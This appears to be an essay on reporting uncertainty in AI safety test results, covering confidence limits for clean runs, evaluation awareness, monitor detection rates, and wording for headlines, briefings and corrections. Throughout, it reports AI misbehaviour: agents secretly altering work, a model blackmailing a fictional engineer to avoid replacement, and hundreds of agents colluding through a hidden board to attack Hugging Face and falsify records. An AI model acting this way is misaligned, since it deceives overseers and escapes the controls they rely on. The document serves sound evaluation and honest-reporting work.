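There is an easy rule for a test in which nothing goes wrong. If a model misbehaves at a true rate of p, the chance that it behaves well in all of n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

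(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If a model has no failures in n test runs, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n when n is large. Zero failures in 300 runs therefore gives an upper limit of about 1%. A model that misbehaves in 1% of runs would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 300.

| Clean runs | Highest rate still compatible (95% limit) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
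| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% |

In the experiment with Kimi K2.6, ten other models each completed 20 runs without secretly altering the work. Pooling those 200 runs gives an upper limit of about 1.5% on the ten models' average rate, but the rate for any one of them could be much higher. A model that secretly altered the work in 10% of runs would still have a 12% chance of not doing so in any of 20 runs.

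Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects. When a study reports that a drug caused no serious harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how many patients took it, for how long, and how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm. Thoroughness matters just as much for AI. If a monitor catches only half of a model's escapes, then after 300 runs without an alarm, the upper limit on the escape rate is about 2%, twice what the simple rule gives.

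A test that finds no harmful answers is still informative. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a reader should learn from 520 test prompts with no harmful answer. This result is about 14 times as likely if the true rate of harm is 0.5% as if it is 1%, so it is strong evidence for the lower rate. But it is only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%, so it hardly helps to distinguish those two rates. Kaur concludes that current test sets are adequate for common harms and far too small for rare, catastrophic ones. A developer could do this calculation before running the test and decide then which claims the result would justify.

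Improving a test can help more than making it bigger. Suppose a skilled team of attackers can make 90% of dangerous models misbehave but only 10% of safe ones. By Kaur's calculation, one failed attempt by this team is as informative as roughly 4,400 clean prompts from an ordinary test of a harm that occurs once in 1,000 prompts. If the team also succeeded against 90% of safe models, the result would not help distinguish safe models from dangerous ones. An escape scenario so extreme that nearly every model fails it has the same problem, although the failure rate makes a good headline.

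### What the margin of error leaves out

A confidence interval shows only how much a result might vary by chance if someone repeated the same test, not how closely the test resembles real life. A researcher who runs an implausible blackmail scenario 10,000 times will get a very narrow interval around the rate for that scenario, but will know no more than before about behavior in real offices.

The upper limit on a model's failure rate also doesn't account for evaluation awareness. If a model passes 300 runs but suspects a test in 96% of them, only 12 runs show how it behaves when it suspects nothing, and the upper limit on its failure rate in that situation is about 22% instead of 1%. More realistic tests would help more than extra runs of the same kind, because the model would recognise nearly all of those too.

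The arithmetic also assumes that the runs are independent, like separate coin tosses. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were not independent, because they were sharing discoveries and giving each other assignments. More than 90% of the 533 agents on the message board when the attack took off joined in. Treating them as 533 separate tests would produce a narrow interval around 90%, but the attack was in an important sense a single event. The next group might do the same, or its first few agents might do something else.

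Testers can count only the kinds of failure that somebody thought to look for, but they can estimate how likely they are to meet a new kind. If they keep finding kinds of failure that they have seen only once, there are probably others they haven't seen at all. For example, if 12 kinds of failure each appear exactly once in 3,000 sessions, the chance that the next session brings a new kind is roughly 12 in 3,000, or 0.4%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops upper limits for this chance and checks them on 4,961 sessions for which the right answer is known. This method works only if the sessions resemble real use.

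Researchers should therefore give the interval and then state these other doubts in words. For example, they could write, "Our monitor detected no escapes in 300 runs of this scenario, which is compatible with a true escape rate of up to about 1% in the scenario. We don't know how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test."

### How METR and Redwood Research stated their limits

METR's independent report on the July attack is a useful example because METR was open about what it couldn't establish in six days. Early in the report, METR lists the seven questions it agreed with OpenAI to answer and the topics it didn't examine, including whether the attack was part of a broader pattern. It marks statements taken from OpenAI with phrases such as "OpenAI stated", so readers can distinguish them from what the investigators checked.

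The report also distinguishes between finding nothing and ruling something out. The investigators found no agent that had edited its own transcript after the fact, but wrote that they couldn't rule it out. They also explained why they thought it unlikely, which is more useful than either statement alone.

An appendix describes how the findings changed between drafts. On their first visit, the investigators began with about 80 transcripts, and OpenAI soon provided 200 more. To check whether these were enough, they took 15 messages about the attack and looked for the agents that had written them, but found only three. They reported that they might be missing important events, and OpenAI then supplied a much fuller set. When they repeated the check with 100 random messages, they traced 93 to the exact action that had produced them. They learned only from the fuller set that agents had successfully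 falsified some records, which a confident report from the first visit would have missed.

METR knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, and it disclosed that this had affected some judgement calls about drafting and editing. It stood by its conclusions, but the disclosure lets readers take this pressure into account.

Redwood Research's summary of the findings, posted the next day, left out some of these limits. It included the dates, the scope and the fact that METR took no payment, but not that METR had free use of OpenAI's models or that one of those models had done most of the reading. Without one more sentence covering these facts, anyone who read only the summary would have missed a good reason for caution.

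### Rewriting a headline and a reassurance

PC Gamer's headline from May 2025 began "Anthropic says its Claude AI will resort to blackmail". A more accurate version is hardly longer:

"Given no other way to avoid replacement, Claude blackmailed a fictional engineer in test"

The headline uses the past tense instead of "will" because the test showed what the model did, not what it will do to customers. "Fictional" makes clear that nobody was hurt, and the opening words state the condition the result depended on. The headline still mentions the blackmail, so it doesn't hide the main finding. It omits the 84% because that figure means little without the scenario and belongs in the story, where it can be explained.

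The reassurance comes from the newsletter The Batch, which called the results of the 16-model study "corner cases rather than significant issues" because nobody had seen such behaviour in real use. It could have written:

"Nobody has yet reported an AI agent blackmailing someone in ordinary use. But few agents today have the access to email and files that the agent had in the test, so we don't know what they would do with it."

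The phrase "Nobody has yet reported" replaces the suggestion that blackmail doesn't happen, because victims may keep quiet and companies may not look for it. The second sentence explains why the lack of cases was weak evidence and gives readers something to watch for. The new version also drops the claim that the problem was insignificant, which the evidence couldn't support. The original statement looked wrong after a real agent tried to pressure a software volunteer, but the new one would still accurately describe what people knew in 2025.

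### Interviews

An editor may use only ten seconds of an expert's interview answer, so it helps to put the condition, the probability, the event and the period into one sentence. If the condition comes first, an editor who wants to quote the probability would have to cut into the middle of the sentence to remove the condition. Paul Christiano could have worded his most widely quoted estimate this way: "If companies keep developing AI as fast as they can, I think there's about a 50% chance that it takes over within three years."

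The next sentence should compare the speaker's estimate with other people's, because experts disagree widely about the risk. A guest who says "I'm more worried than most people in my field" lets listeners know about the disagreement without weakening the warning. A guest who is less worried than most should say so too.

Experts also need to separate what they found from what they expect. Ajeya Cotra did this by writing near the top of the post on Planned Obsolescence that "All opinions are my personal view", separate from the joint investigation. On a podcast, the speaker has to make the distinction aloud, preferably right alongside the forecast: "We found that 700 agents joined the attack. My own guess, which isn't in the report, is that it will happen again."

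Some experts dislike giving numbers because a guess can then sound like a measurement. Wintle and colleagues report that analysts in a Canadian intelligence unit had the same objection when their managers introduced numbers beside words such as "very unlikely". The analysts got used to it, and the numbers made people pay more attention to their judgements. An expert can give an estimate without presenting it as a measurement by saying, "About one in ten, but that's a judgement and I haven't measured it." If an expert says only that there is "a real risk", the interviewer can ask what number they have in mind, over what period, and what would lower it.

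### Briefings for lawmakers

A written briefing has room for more detail, and its readers may be about to vote. It should start with the decision they face and then explain which findings are relevant to it. Stating each finding separately from the confidence in it, as climate scientists do, would have helped in reporting the July attack. The confidence levels in this example are judgements based on the published accounts.

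| Finding | Confidence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| About 700 AI agents took part in the attack | High | Investigators had records from the agents behind nearly all activity on the message board |
| They mainly wanted to learn how the test's scorer worked | Medium | The agents' written reasoning supports this, but an AI labelled much of it, and OpenAI puts more emphasis on the search for solutions |
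| No model weights left OpenAI | Medium | No account reports a theft, but OpenAI's report doesn't explicitly rule one out |
| Agents at other companies would behave the same way | Low | The investigation didn't examine this |

Based on the first finding alone, a lawmaker could support stronger barriers around tests. A search for runaway copies would depend on the third finding, so its supporters should ask OpenAI for a clear answer before funding it.

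Briefings should also define their terms, particularly those that appear in a bill. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) stated that OpenAI's agents "escaped its control". That wording is reasonable in ordinary English, but the incident meets only some researchers' definitions of loss of control, and a reporting duty could depend on which definition applies.

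The House of Lords Library used the phrase "high uncertainty" about loss of control. The phrase is accurate but gives members little help, because some may take it as a reason to wait and others as a reason to hurry. In the experiments, vague statements like this also lowered trust. If researchers can't honestly give a range, the briefing can list what evidence is missing and who could supply it.

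### Corrections

First accounts of an incident will often be wrong, because people publish them before anyone has read the records. OpenAI's account of 21 July was out of date within weeks. An early statement does less damage if it lists what the organisation hasn't checked yet and gives a date for an update. Saying "We don't yet know how many agents took part, or when this began" would have prepared readers for the two biggest surprises in the August reports.

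A correction should give the old claim, the new one, and whether the conclusion changes. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that "Thousands of AI agents" had used the secret message board. METR's figure was roughly 1,200. A good correction would read: "About 1,200 agents used the message board, not thousands. OpenAI had started tens of thousands in the same tests, and most never found it." The second sentence explains the likely source of the confusion. The attack was just as serious, so the article's argument for better security can stand.

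Corrections also need to reach the people who repeated the mistake. After Dwarkesh Patel withdrew the claim that the July agents had access to their own weights, a newsletter that had quoted it still carried the old wording. An author who changes an important claim can write to the outlets that quoted it. Companies have more people to notify, since their first statements also end up in press releases about bills. When Anthropic withdrew its view that its incidents were mostly operational failures, anyone who had used that view to argue against regulation needed to know.

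### Whether careful wording gets ignored

An obvious objection is that few people read careful reports. Patel's essay about secret civilizations went viral, and METR's 91-page report seems unlikely to do the same. If researchers qualify every claim, the public will get its picture of AI from people who leave out the uncertainty.

Researchers have good reason to write the short version of their findings themselves. Careful wording doesn't have to be dull. "Hundreds of AI agents that were supposed to be isolated found each other and attacked another company" is accurate and would make most people want to read on. The experiments on trust also suggest that a few extra words can be enough to convey uncertainty, since the BBC's readers noticed a range that took up only half a line. A condition on a finding belongs in the first sentence if a reader would act differently without it, and the rest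 can go further down.

A more serious objection is that cautious language can hide danger. Companies can call a break-in "unexpected behaviour", and opponents of regulation can cite any admission of doubt as a reason to do nothing. But vagueness causes this problem more than precision does. "We found no escapes in 300 runs" sounds safe until researchers add that the true rate could be 1%. At that rate, a model that performs a million similar tasks could escape 10,000 times.

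Researchers can also point out when their uncertainty doesn't affect the decision. Suppose an attack by AI agents would cost a company $100 million, and the company could prevent it by spending $500,000 on a better sandbox. The spending is worthwhile if the chance of an attack is above 0.5%. One expert may put that chance at 1% and another at 20%, but both should recommend buying the sandbox.
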